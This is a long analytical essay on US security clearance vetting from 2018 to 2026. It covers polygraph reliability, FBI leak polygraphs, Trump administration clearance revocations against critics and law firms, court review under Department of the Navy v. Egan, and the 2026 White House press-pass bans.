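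The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) describes an example from the report. An agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and can make the test more or less strict:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | About 1,600 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | About 40 |

Under the strict setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. Even a working version of Canada's fruit machine would have had the same problem. The lenient setting clears most innocent people but also eight of the ten spies. The example assumes that no spy has learned to beat the test, so real results could be worse.

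Defenders of the polygraph say it can deter spies and persuade people to admit things they would otherwise hide. Both benefits are plausible, and investigators can check an admission against other evidence. This supports treating a failed test as a reason to ask more questions, but not as proof that someone lied. In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs for general screening of applicants and employees when it had no specific reason to test them, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007).

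### The FBI's questions about its director

In April 2025 FBI Director Kash Patel ordered polygraph tests to find out who was leaking to the press. A spokesperson said the leaks were serious and involved "potential damage to security protocols at the bureau" (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). Polygraphs are better suited to investigating a specific event, such as a leak, than to general screening, and an agency has good reason to investigate leaks that endanger its security.

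That July the New York Times reported that the FBI had asked some employees whether they had said anything negative about Patel himself. The newspaper based this claim on two sources, according to Adnkronos' *N.Y. Times, FBI employees' loyalty tested by lie detector* (2025). Dozens of officials had been asked to take a lie detector test, but it was unclear how many were asked about Patel.

If the accounts are right, the question fails the first part of the test for political abuse, because criticising the director has no demonstrated link to disclosing secrets. Many employees complain about their boss without calling a reporter, even if, as an examiner might argue, someone who leaked an embarrassing story about Patel probably disliked him. Asking directly about contact with the reporter would be more useful and would not require anyone to confess an opinion.

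Patel also waived the polygraph test for his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other new senior officials he had brought in, according to Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025). A former senior FBI official and several other government officials told the outlet that people normally had to pass the test before seeing the most sensitive classified information. A waiver does not show that someone is untrustworthy, especially when the test is so unreliable. But if the director considers the test important enough to use on career staff, his own appointees should need a good reason to skip it.

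The testing continued in 2026. Lyn (2026), in *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers*, relays an MS NOW report that Patel had ordered tests for more than two dozen people, including members of his security detail and computer staff. FBI spokesman Ben Williamson declined to comment on whether Patel had ordered them. On 12 May Patel told the Senate, "I don't order any polygraph tests". According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the New York Times reported that several people familiar with the recent tests said he had ordered them. McHardy (2026), in *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*, reported that by November the Justice Department was threatening its top officials with lie detector tests.

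Most of what is publicly known about the questions and orders comes from unnamed sources, so Patel deserves some of the same caution that Bailey did. The reporters who interviewed Patel's accusers at least know who they are, while Richardson's board did not know who had accused Bailey. Patel has also been able to publicly deny the claim about ordering tests. The examiners' lists of questions and the written requests for the tests would be better evidence than either side's account, and an inspector could compare them with the leaks that the FBI said it was investigating.

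## Withdrawing access: clearance revocations against political opponents, 2018 to 2026

President Clinton's 1995 order requires an agency that revokes someone's clearance to give written reasons, consider a reply and allow an appeal. Since 2018, however, President Donald Trump and his appointees have often withdrawn access by announcing the names first. Many of those named had criticised Trump, investigated him or worked for his opponents. The administration says that these people abused the public's trust and that the president is entitled to take away their access.

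| Date | Who lost access | How | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2018 | John Brennan, former CIA director | Presidential statement | "Erratic" conduct and false statements |
| 20 January 2025 | 49 signers of a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, and John Bolton | Executive order | Election interference; for Bolton, a memoir containing sensitive information |
| 7 February 2025 | Joe Biden | Social media post | Biden's 2021 decision about Trump; poor memory |
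| 25 February 2025 | Lawyers at Covington & Burling | Memorandum | "Weaponization" of government |
| 6 March to 9 April 2025 | Staff of five more law firms | Executive orders | The firms' clients, hiring and diversity policies |
| 21 March 2025 | 15 named people and the rest of Biden's family | Memorandum | "National interest" |
| 9 April 2025 | Chris Krebs and Miles Taylor | Memorandums | Censorship (Krebs); leaking (Taylor) |
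| 19 August 2025 | 37 current and former officials | Memorandum posted on X | Politicising or leaking intelligence |
| 7 August 2026 | Frank Kendall, former Air Force secretary | Pentagon post on X | Leaking classified information |

### John Brennan

Former heads of intelligence agencies have traditionally kept their clearances, partly so that their successors can consult them and partly as a courtesy. In the White House's *Statement on the Revocation of the Security Clearance* (2018), Trump said that neither reason still applied to Brennan, who had run the CIA under President Obama and later became a harsh critic of Trump. He complained of Brennan's "erratic conduct and behavior" and his "wild outbursts on the internet and television".

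Trump also accused Brennan of misleading Congress. In 2014 Brennan denied that CIA officers had improperly looked at congressional staff's computer files, and the agency's inspector general then found that they had. Honesty is a recognised criterion for a clearance, so this was a fair subject for a review. But Trump acted on it only after 19 months in office. He said at the time that he had to do "something" about the "rigged" investigation of Russian election interference, according to Japan Today's *Brennan considers legal action to stop clearance revocations*. He was also considering action against nine other people, including James Comey, the FBI director he had fired.

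Senator Rand Paul's office (2018) applauded Trump's decision to revoke John Brennan's clearance and accused Brennan of "monetizing and making partisan political use of his clearance". Critics and nonpartisan experts called the decision an unprecedented politicisation of the clearance process, according to PBS's *Trump to revoke security clearance of CIA director John Brennan*. Trump's statement was dated 26 July, almost three weeks before its release, so the White House may have held it back until it needed to change the subject.

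It is unclear whether Brennan ever lost his clearance. According to Talking Points Memo's *WH Can't Even Follow Through On Trolling*, a White House spokesman said the order took effect immediately, but a senior official said the paperwork was delayed while colleagues looked for reasons to cut off other people's access. Brennan said the government had not contacted him. In 2019 a source told the New York Times that the White House had never completed the process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump never revoked John Brennan's security clearance*. If that's right, the announcement was a public punishment that didn't protect any secrets.

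### The letter about Hunter Biden's laptop

In October 2020 the New York Post published material from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had left at a repair shop. Fifty-one former intelligence officials then signed a letter saying the story looked like a Russian information operation, but added that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop was genuine, and prosecutors used it as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024.

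On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to revoke any clearances the signers still held. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Holding Former Government Officials Accountable for Election Interference* (2025), lists 49 of them and notes that the other two had died. The list includes Brennan and David Buckley, the inspector general whose finding Trump had cited against Brennan in 2018.

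The order accuses the signers of coordinating with the Biden campaign and using the prestige of the intelligence agencies to manipulate an election. There is some evidence of coordination. Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director who organised the letter, told Congress in 2023 that a call from Antony Blinken, then a campaign adviser, had prompted the letter and that he had wanted to help Biden win. Blinken said he had not asked for a letter.

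Trump did not accuse the signers of revealing secrets. They had submitted the letter to the CIA's prepublication review board, which checks former officials' writing for classified information. Trump's order mentions the submission to point out that senior CIA officials knew about the letter in advance, but submitting it also means that the signers had followed the rule that protects secrets.

The order also covered John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, whose 2020 memoir Trump said was "rife with sensitive information". Bolton replied that the government had cleared the book after an intense review, and the Justice Department under Biden ended a criminal investigation into it, according to KVIA. But a federal judge who refused to block publication in 2020 thought Bolton was likely revealing classified information. In October 2025 a grand jury indicted Bolton on charges of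 keeping national defence information and sending some of it to relatives, and he pleaded not guilty. Those charges can't have been the reason for the order, because they came nine months later and concerned private notes. Bolton is still a more plausible security risk than someone who only signed the letter.

### Biden, Harris, Clinton, Cheney and the prosecutors

Trump announced on 7 February 2025 that he was ending Biden's access. His memorandum of 21 March, the White House's *Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information from Specified Individuals* (2025), added Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and a dozen others. They included:

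- New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who had won a civil fraud case against Trump, and the Manhattan prosecutor Alvin Bragg, whose office had convicted him of falsifying business records
- Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, the two Republicans on the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021
- Fiona Hill and Alexander Vindman, who had testified in Trump's first impeachment, and Mark Zaid, a lawyer for the whistleblower whose complaint led to it

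The memorandum gives the same reason for everyone, that their access is "no longer in the national interest". It doesn't allege that any of them mishandled secrets. Trump told agencies to revoke "any active" clearances, though some of the people probably had none. He also barred all of them from entering secure government buildings without an escort.

Besides revoking clearances, Trump withdrew the guards protecting several former officials who had criticised him, including his former secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, who faced threats from Iran, according to *Trump says he's revoking Biden's security clearance and ending intelligence briefings* (Superville, 2025).

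### Law firms and Chris Krebs

The first law firm affected was Covington & Burling, some of whose lawyers had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump. In February 2025, Trump suspended those lawyers' clearances and ordered a review of the firm's government contracts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Suspension of Security Clearances* (2025) described this as a response to "partisan actors who exploit their positions for political gain".

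The next order covered everyone at a firm. On 6 March Trump told agencies to suspend every clearance held at Perkins Coie, pending a review, according to the Federal Register's *Addressing Risks From Perkins Coie LLP* (2025). Agencies also had to restrict the staff's access to federal buildings, limit official contact with them and avoid hiring them without a waiver. Government contractors had to disclose any business with the firm, and agencies had to try to end any contract for which a contractor had hired it.

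Trump said that Perkins Coie, while representing Clinton's 2016 campaign, had hired the research company behind a "false 'dossier'" about him. He also said that the firm had worked to overturn election laws and that it discriminated by race in hiring. Similar orders followed against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, and Jenner & Block had employed one of his prosecutors, Andrew Weissmann, according to Practice Source.

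Paul Weiss made a deal with the White House within a week. Trump withdrew the order, and the firm promised $40 million of free legal work on causes he supported. The other four firms sued and won in the lower courts, and their cases went to appeal.

Trump used the same approach against Chris Krebs, whom he had dismissed as head of the government's cybersecurity agency in November 2020 after Krebs vouched for the security of that year's election. In a memorandum in April 2025, Trump revoked Krebs's clearance, ordered an investigation of his time in government and suspended clearances at his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. He accused Krebs of censoring conservatives and of falsely denying that the election was "rigged and stolen". Courts and recounts had found no fraud that could have changed the result, so Trump was penalising Krebs partly for an accurate statement about the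 election.

On the same day, Trump revoked the clearance of Miles Taylor, a former homeland security official who had criticised him in an anonymous newspaper article in 2018. He also suspended clearances at organisations associated with Taylor, including the University of Pennsylvania, where Taylor had taught.

### The 37 officials and Frank Kendall

On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, posted a memorandum on X revoking the clearances of 37 people, and said Trump had directed the revocations. She accused them as a group of politicising intelligence, leaking it or breaking professional standards, without saying who had done what. Some had worked on the intelligence agencies' finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election on Trump's behalf, according to Newsday's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

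Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, learned that he was on Gabbard's list when a friend emailed to ask what he had done. In *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026), published by a group of former national security officials, he says he got no warning, interview or specific allegation, and still doesn't know the reason. He believes the purpose was to frighten people still in government into silence. He can't know Gabbard's motive, but a serving officer who reads such a list can't tell which conduct to avoid, and may decide to avoid any disagreement.

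A year later the Pentagon withdrew access from Frank Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, accused him of telling a media outlet classified details about Air Force One's capabilities. Unlike most of the people Trump and Gabbard had named, Kendall faced a specific accusation about secrets. He learned of the decision from a post on X, according to *Former Air Force Secretary To Sue Over Clearance Revocation* (Red Badger, 2026), a repost of an Overt Defense article. He denied disclosing anything classified, said he would sue, and hired Zaid.

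### How the method changed

Paul Clement, the lawyer for the four firms, told an appeals court that Trump had taken a "blunderbuss" approach instead of the usual case-by-case analysis under the thirteen guidelines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). Whether or not the president has to follow the guidelines, they require officials to ask questions that he skipped. An adjudicator would have asked whether signing the letter was relevant to how each signer handled secrets. The answers could have differed among the 49 signers, but Trump gave them all the same penalty.

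Trump was not the first president to intervene in an individual case. Eisenhower personally cut off Oppenheimer's access to classified information in 1953, but he did so secretly and a hearing followed. Trump announced his decisions publicly, usually with no later hearing, so most of the damage to a person's reputation was done by the announcement, before they could reply.

The second change was to penalise people and organisations connected with the target. Revoking one lawyer's clearance affects that lawyer's classified work, but the orders against the firms also affected colleagues who had never met Clinton or Mueller, and gave every client with a government contract a reason to hire another firm.

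Some contact with employers is normal when a person loses a clearance. The March memorandum told agencies to inform private employers when someone on the list lost access, and an employer needs to know that to stop showing the person secrets. Suspending the clearances of everyone else at SentinelOne did not help keep secrets from Krebs, and Trump alleged no wrongdoing by his colleagues.

### What losing a clearance costs

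A retired official who no longer does classified work can keep a pension and may lose only an occasional briefing and the standing that a clearance brings. But according to Trump's January order, several of the letter's signers had contracts with the CIA. People with such contracts can lose part of their income when they lose their clearance, and the government loses their advice. Gabbard's list also included serving officials, who may be unable to do their jobs at all without a clearance. One was Vinh Nguyen, the chief data scientist at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

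A national security lawyer who loses his clearance can lose clients. Zaid represents intelligence employees and whistleblowers, whose cases often depend on classified documents. Without a clearance, he could not read those documents or discuss them with his clients, who might then have to choose between a lawyer they trusted and one who could see the evidence. A federal judge ordered the government to restore Zaid's access in December 2025, and the government appealed.

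The harm that revoked clearances do to a company depends less on how many of its employees hold them than on who those employees are and what its customers do. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after Trump's order, saying that he would fight it outside the company. A defence contractor could suffer far more. The National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* says that a company could lose its eligibility for classified work if one of its officers loses a clearance.

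The rule on contractors was the main threat to Perkins Coie. The firm told a court that its 15 largest clients brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue and that all of them had government contracts or competed for them. It also said that clients had begun to leave within days of the order. Those clients had much more reason to worry about their contracts than about whether their lawyers could read classified documents. The Paul Weiss deal shows that this pressure could work even on a large and wealthy firm.

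### The administration's case

The administration argues first that the president controls access to classified information. White House spokesman Harrison Fields called clearance decisions "core executive powers" that lie "well outside the judiciary's authority", according to The Blaze's *Lawfare wins again*. In May 2026, a Justice Department lawyer went further, telling the D.C. Circuit that courts could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, including race or religion (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

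Even critics accept that the president has wide authority over clearances, and nobody has a right to receive secrets after leaving office. A new president also has good reason not to be bound by his predecessor's choice of confidants. But the authority to revoke a clearance doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one. If a president revoked the clearances of everyone born in Ohio, his constitutional authority to do so would not be evidence that they were security risks.

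The second argument is that former officials misused their titles. Voters may give special weight to people who once read the intelligence, but can't check what those people know. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst who supported Trump's order, called the laptop letter "fraudulent" in *Next Steps for President Donald Trump's Executive Order* (Fleitz 2025). He said it asserted that the story was Russian disinformation. The signers had stated only a suspicion, but many readers took it as a finding, and Biden relied on the letter in a televised debate.

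Former officials who lend their authority to a campaign can damage trust in the intelligence agencies. That would justify a rule against doing so, if it applied to both parties and people knew about it beforehand. Trump declared that clearance holders "should not use their clearance status to influence U.S. elections" in the order that punished the signers, more than four years after their letter. He did not apply the principle to the more than 200 retired generals and admirals who had endorsed him in 2020. The administration could answer that the officers gave an opinion about a candidate and did not claim to be analysing a foreign operation. That difference is real, and anyone writing an even-handed rule would have to specify which kind of statement it covered.

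The third argument is that Biden withdrew Trump's access first. In February 2021 Biden said that Trump should not receive the intelligence briefings that former presidents usually get, "because of his erratic behavior unrelated to the insurrection" (Times of Israel, *Biden says Trump shouldn't get intelligence briefings due to 'erratic behavior'*, 2021). He asked what value the briefings had, "other than the fact he might slip and say something". Four years later Trump cited this precedent when ending Biden's briefings, and added that special counsel Robert Hur had described Biden's memory as poor.

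The comparison is partly fair. Biden ended briefings for Trump, a political rival, based on his own judgment of Trump's character and without a formal process, and he used nearly the same word that Trump had used about Brennan. But there were also ordinary security grounds for ending the briefings. Susan Gordon, a senior intelligence official in Trump's first administration, had urged Biden to do so because of Trump's foreign business interests, and Trump reportedly owed about $400 million.

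Trump had comparable grounds for cutting off Biden. Hur had investigated Biden's handling of classified documents and severely criticised it, though he recommended no charges. Prosecutors had charged Trump with illegally keeping classified records, but a judge dismissed the case. Each president had a plausible security reason and an obvious political motive for acting against the other. Trump can reasonably cite Biden's decision to defend ending Biden's briefings, but not to defend penalising a law firm's clients.

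### FBI employees suspended after January 6

Republicans had also complained about political vetting before Trump returned to office. Marcus Allen, who analysed intelligence for the FBI in Charlotte, North Carolina, had emailed colleagues links to articles questioning the official account of the attack on the Capitol. The FBI suspended his clearance in January 2022. Every FBI employee needs a clearance, so he also lost his pay.

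The FBI revoked Allen's clearance in May 2023, shortly before he testified to a House subcommittee. It told Congress that he had expressed sympathy for people who used force against the government, and that he had failed to give an agent relevant information about a suspect in the attack. The agent closed the case, and the FBI later learned that the suspect had assaulted police officers. Allen said that he was loyal, that collecting such material was part of his job, and that the FBI was punishing him for questioning its leaders.

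Stephen Friend, an FBI agent in Florida, lost his clearance after refusing in August 2022 to take part in the arrest of a January 6 suspect. He said the planned use of an armed tactical team was excessive. The FBI also accused him of copying documents to an unauthorised flash drive, which would be a security concern whatever his politics.

In May 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the department was not following the law that protects whistleblowers who hold security clearances. The law lets an employee take a retaliation complaint to the inspector general if a clearance suspension lasts more than a year, but the department's rules did not provide for this. He was also concerned that officials could use long unpaid suspensions to pressure employees into resigning. He did not rule on whether the FBI had retaliated against Allen.

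A few weeks later, Allen's lawyers announced that the FBI had restored his clearance and agreed to pay him for the 27 months he had gone without salary. He agreed to resign, although the FBI said it had resolved its original concerns. The bureau settled with several other suspended employees in 2025, after Patel became director.

Allen's lawyers, a group called Empower Oversight, also published notes from another employee's clearance investigation. FBI investigators had asked the employee's colleagues whether he had voiced support for Trump or objected to the Covid-19 vaccine. Neither question had been shown to be relevant to protecting secrets. In 2025, the FBI reportedly asked employees about criticising Patel, Trump's FBI director, and that question has the same fault.

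### Access without the ordinary checks

Officials can also favour allies by letting them skip vetting. On 20 January 2025 Trump told agencies to grant immediate interim Top Secret access, for up to six months, to everyone on a list from the White House counsel. He blamed a backlog left by the Biden administration.

A new president needs his staff to start work before their investigations finish. In early 2025 even the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days, against a target of 114, according to a GAO figure cited by Homeland Security News Wire. But staff ordinarily get interim access only after the forms and quick checks, whereas Trump's order granted access before them.

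Temporary exceptions to vetting can last, as they did for Natalie Harp, one of Trump's closest aides. She worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the clearance process, according to an MS NOW report relayed by Homeland Security News Wire. She reportedly declined to begin several times, and submitted her forms only after colleagues raised concerns and Trump intervened. She has since received a clearance.

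Harp may have been on the interim list, in which case her six months ended in July 2025. Nobody has shown that she misused any information, and a president may share secrets with an aide he trusts. But his trust doesn't show whether she has debts or foreign contacts that he may not know about. A career employee who declined for a year to fill in the form would be unlikely to keep access to secrets.

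Trump's first administration had dealt with the problem differently. Tricia Newbold, a White House security official, told a House committee in 2019 that her superiors had overruled staff recommendations to deny access to 25 people. The staff's concerns included foreign influence, finances and criminal conduct. Committee Republicans replied that by her own account only four or five of the cases were very serious. Overruling an adjudicator can be unwise, but the official who does it at least knows what the investigators found. In Harp's case, there was apparently no investigation for more than a year.

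### Three cases under the test

Trump presented Perkins Coie as a national security concern because of its work for Clinton, its election lawsuits and its hiring policies. Even if true, these accusations would be weak evidence about whether a lawyer who joined in 2023 could keep secrets. The two partners most closely associated with the Steele dossier had left in 2021. Trump also suspended clearances at the firm before any review of the people who held them.

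The best evidence of unequal treatment is the case of the law firm Paul Weiss. Trump dropped the order against it once the firm agreed to terms that included $40 million of free legal work, while firms that sued remained under their orders until judges blocked them. The free work would not have reduced any risk that Paul Weiss's lawyers posed to the country's secrets. The Perkins Coie order fails all three parts of the test.

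**Marcus Allen.** Sympathy for political violence is a recognised reason to doubt someone's allegiance, and withholding information about a suspect would be serious for any FBI employee. But sending colleagues sceptical articles is weak evidence of either. So whether the case fails the first part depends on what Allen knew about the suspect, which he and the FBI dispute.

Allen's case began with his conduct at work, and the FBI investigated and heard his appeal. The FBI therefore did better on the second part than Trump's orders did, although 27 months without pay was close to a punishment. Judging the third part would require comparing his case with those of employees who circulated articles sympathetic to other violent protests, and nobody has published such a comparison. The questions about Trump in the other employee's file are a reason to make one. The FBI's decision to restore Allen's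 clearance suggests that its evidence was weak, but does not prove that it suspended the clearance because of his politics.

**Frank Kendall's** case is hard to judge. Leaking classified information is obviously linked to the risk, so the criterion passes the first part of the test. Kendall had also overseen the programme to build the next Air Force One, so he knew things worth protecting. He left office four months before Qatar gave Trump the jet at the centre of the dispute, but he could still have described a classified capability that the jet lacked.

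In July 2026 the New York Times quoted Kendall as saying that the jet had been converted too quickly for the "normal" modifications and that he was surprised to see Trump use it abroad. Neither remark obviously reveals a secret. If the accusation rests only on these remarks, the Pentagon may have punished him for embarrassing the president, who had reportedly been furious about leaks concerning the jet. But the Pentagon may have evidence of another conversation that it could not describe publicly without repeating the leak.

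It could have told Kendall, though, because he held a clearance until that day. An official could have shown him the allegation in a secure room and heard his answer before Parnell posted anything. Kendall said nobody had told him what he was supposed to have revealed. An agency may need to cut off a suspected leaker at once, but it can do so without announcing his guilt. On what is known, the case fails the second part unless a proper review followed.

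The third part depends on how the Pentagon treated other people who talked to reporters about the jet. If a former official who praised it had disclosed similar details and kept his clearance, Kendall would be more likely to have lost his for criticizing it. The Pentagon's leak inquiry should also show whether investigators identified a classified disclosure and traced it to Kendall, or started with him and then looked for one.

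## Who can review a vetting decision: courts, Congress and inspectors

Kendall's lawsuit will be part of a case on behalf of several people who have lost clearances since January 2025, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). His lawyer, Mark Zaid, hasn't named the others. The plaintiffs will all have to overcome a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a labourer at a submarine base, which the Justice Department interprets as barring judges from reviewing clearance disputes at all.

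### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Thomas Egan worked at a naval facility in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. The Navy refused him the security clearance his job required because of his criminal convictions, some of which he had left off his application, and his past drinking problems. It then removed him from the job because he lacked a clearance.

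Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the Board could examine the Navy's reasons for refusing him a clearance, or only confirm that his job needed one and that he didn't have it. An appeals court had sided with Egan because no law stopped the Board from examining the reasons. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun accepted that there is usually a presumption in favour of review, but wrote that it "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security", as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

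Blackmun's main reason was that a clearance decision is a prediction. An adjudicator must judge whether someone might give up secrets in future, perhaps under pressure nobody has yet applied, whereas a criminal court decides whether someone did a particular thing. Blackmun doubted that an outside board could determine how much of that risk an agency should accept. He also pointed out that the two bodies' rules conflicted. The Navy could grant a clearance only if doing so was "clearly consistent" with national security, while the Board made agencies prove their case on the balance of the evidence. Under the Board's rule, doubts would have counted in Egan's favour.

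The Board could still check whether the Navy had followed the required steps and whether it could have moved Egan to a job that didn't need a clearance. Blackmun wrote that courts should stay out of such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so he seems to have thought Congress could authorize courts to review them.

Egan's case was about what one statute allowed one board to do. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, complains that officials and scholars often cite the case as proof of unchecked presidential power. The law journal article *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* also treats it as a ruling on a statute, but concedes that Blackmun made broader statements about the separation of powers, calling a clearance "a sensitive and inherently discretionary judgment call". Judges have relied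 on those statements ever since. The D.C. Circuit's *Ronnie Foote v. Ernest Moniz* recounts that the court used them in 1999 to reject claims that job applicants had brought under the main law against employment discrimination.

### Webster v. Doe

Less than four months after Egan lost, the Supreme Court ruled on the CIA's dismissal of an employee identified only as John Doe. He had joined the agency as a clerk-typist in 1973, earned consistently excellent performance reports and become a covert electronics technician. In January 1982 he told a CIA security officer that he was gay. The agency put him on leave almost immediately and later dismissed him.

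A 1947 law let the CIA's director dismiss any employee "in his discretion" whenever he thought it advisable for the country. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing the director's use of that power. But the Court let Doe, the dismissed employee, argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress must say clearly when it wants to bar constitutional claims and had not done so. The CIA objected that such cases would mean "rummaging around" in its affairs, and the Court answered that trial judges could limit the evidence each side had to produce.

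Doe was allowed to sue but lost in 1993. His case concerned a dismissal, and Egan had made no constitutional claim, so neither decision settles what happens when someone claims that the government revoked a clearance for an unconstitutional reason. Most of the current lawsuits raise that question.

### What judges will and won't look at

Lower courts ask whether they can decide a claim without judging how much of a security risk the person was. The National Law Review describes the four appeals below, which had different results.

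| Case | What the person challenged | Did the court review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mowery (Fourth Circuit, 2022) | The CIA's refusal to process him for an assignment after a psychological evaluation | No |
| Johnson (Fifth Circuit, 2024) | Surveillance, reports to the Navy and dismissal by the contractor Raytheon | No |
| Gonzales (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Loss of a certificate of physical and medical fitness at a nuclear site | Yes |
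| Shiba (Seventh Circuit, 2026) | A year-long wait for a clearance, after which the agency withdrew its job offer | No |

Nathan Mowery said the CIA had discriminated against him because of his religion. The agency said it had never formally denied him a clearance. But a psychologist had assessed his reliability, judgment and ability to protect secrets, and the court treated the result as the same kind of prediction the Navy had made about Egan. The court therefore would not review his claim, even though he had received no detailed reasons and could not appeal inside the agency.

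Roman Gonzales, a security officer, could sue for disability discrimination because judges can decide whether a guard is fit for his duties without knowing about espionage. Dored Shiba said that an immigration agency had delayed his clearance to punish him for earlier discrimination complaints, while the agency said his background investigation had raised serious issues. The Seventh Circuit held that it could not test Shiba's claim without judging the agency's reasons. An agency can therefore keep an applicant out by delaying his clearance, without ever having to defend a decision.

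The Johnson ruling extended this protection to a private employer. Dana Johnson said Raytheon had retaliated against him for raising concerns about its work for the Navy. The Navy had found that he broke security rules, and the court would not question that finding. Judge Stephen Higginson dissented because he did not think the Egan decision should protect a contractor accused of punishing a whistleblower.

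All four people sued under ordinary statutes. The plaintiffs in the political cases rely mainly on the Constitution, as Doe did, and say that the president has openly stated an unlawful motive.

### Zaid and the law firms

Zaid was one of the 15 people Trump named in a March 2025 memorandum. On 23 December 2025, Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from applying it to him. Ali wrote that the case involved "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers" and other clients with complaints about the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025). The government restored Zaid's access the following January.

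The order did not cover the other 14 people or guarantee that Zaid would keep his clearance. The government told Ali that it would obey, but that intelligence agencies might try to revoke the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. Ali had to decide whether the president could revoke a lawyer's clearance because of his clients, not whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets.

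Kendall's claim is harder. If he asks a judge to rule that he didn't leak anything, he is asking for roughly what Egan wanted. He might do better to argue that the Pentagon gave him no chance to answer. But judges generally hold that nobody has a property right in a clearance, which weakens any claim that the government took it without due process.

The law firms won more than Zaid did. Four district judges permanently blocked the orders against the firms that sued. In the Susman Godfrey case, Judge Loren AliKhan ruled that the order was retaliation that violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department appealed, told the court in March 2026 that it was dropping the appeals, and then changed its mind. It has since asked the D.C. Circuit to rule on each section of the orders separately, so that some could survive if others fell, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*.

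The sections on clearances have the best chance of surviving. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reports that at the hearing on 14 May, Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether precedent left the court any room to decide the clearance dispute. But the judges asked the government why it sometimes cited national security and sometimes the "national interest". The difference matters because Blackmun deferred to officials' expertise in protecting secrets. A president's view of the national interest can cover almost anything, including whom a law firm hires, and security officers have no special expertise in such matters.

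If the court revived only the clearance sections, the firms would still be free of the threat to their clients' government contracts. Judges can assess that threat without seeing classified information.

The D.C. Circuit heard Zaid's appeal on the same day, and he also appears to be waiting for a ruling. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that on 19 November the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, still spoke of the law-firm decision as pending. He thought the government might appeal to the Supreme Court, especially if the judges disagreed. *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* (Knezevich, 2026) reports that on 17 November a federal judge in Washington ordered the White House to hand over records about the orders and the deals some firms made. Those records may be better evidence of motive than the published orders.

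### The White House press passes

On 18 September 2026 Trump announced that he was banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House because of their "constant 'reporting'" of "FAKE NEWS". When their reporters arrived the next day, the Secret Service took away their hard passes, which let journalists enter the grounds without an escort. Seventy-eight journalists lost their passes.

The outlets sued on 21 September. The next day the White House sent them letters saying that their work had threatened national security "and/or spread falsehoods", according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump's White House ban targeting CNN, MS NOW and Politico*. Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, restored the passes temporarily on 24 September and for the rest of the lawsuit on 13 October. He found that Trump had probably banned the outlets because he thought their reporting was inaccurate and biased,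 and called the security reason a "post-hoc justification".

Kelly had several grounds for this besides the dates:

- Trump had not mentioned security when he announced the ban, or later that day when reporters asked him for a particular reason.
- Most of the articles on the White House's list were by journalists who didn't hold hard passes.
- One Politico article came from a press call that the White House itself had organised.
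- The White House had renewed a CNN reporter's pass several months after CNN published one of the stories, according to Gosztola (2026), in *No 'National Security' Defense For Trump Banning Press, Judge Rules*.

The Justice Department argued that access to the White House is a privilege and that the outlets had published sensitive details, including some about a bunker under the new ballroom. Kelly agreed that the government was not "powerless when its true aim is to protect national security" (Associated Press, *Judge extends order blocking Trump from banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico*, 2026). But the department gave him no evidence, classified or unclassified, that any of the stories had done harm. He wrote that the record contained practically nothing about security "to which the Court can defer" (The Western Journal, *Federal Judge Sides with CNN, Politico, MS NOW*, 2026).

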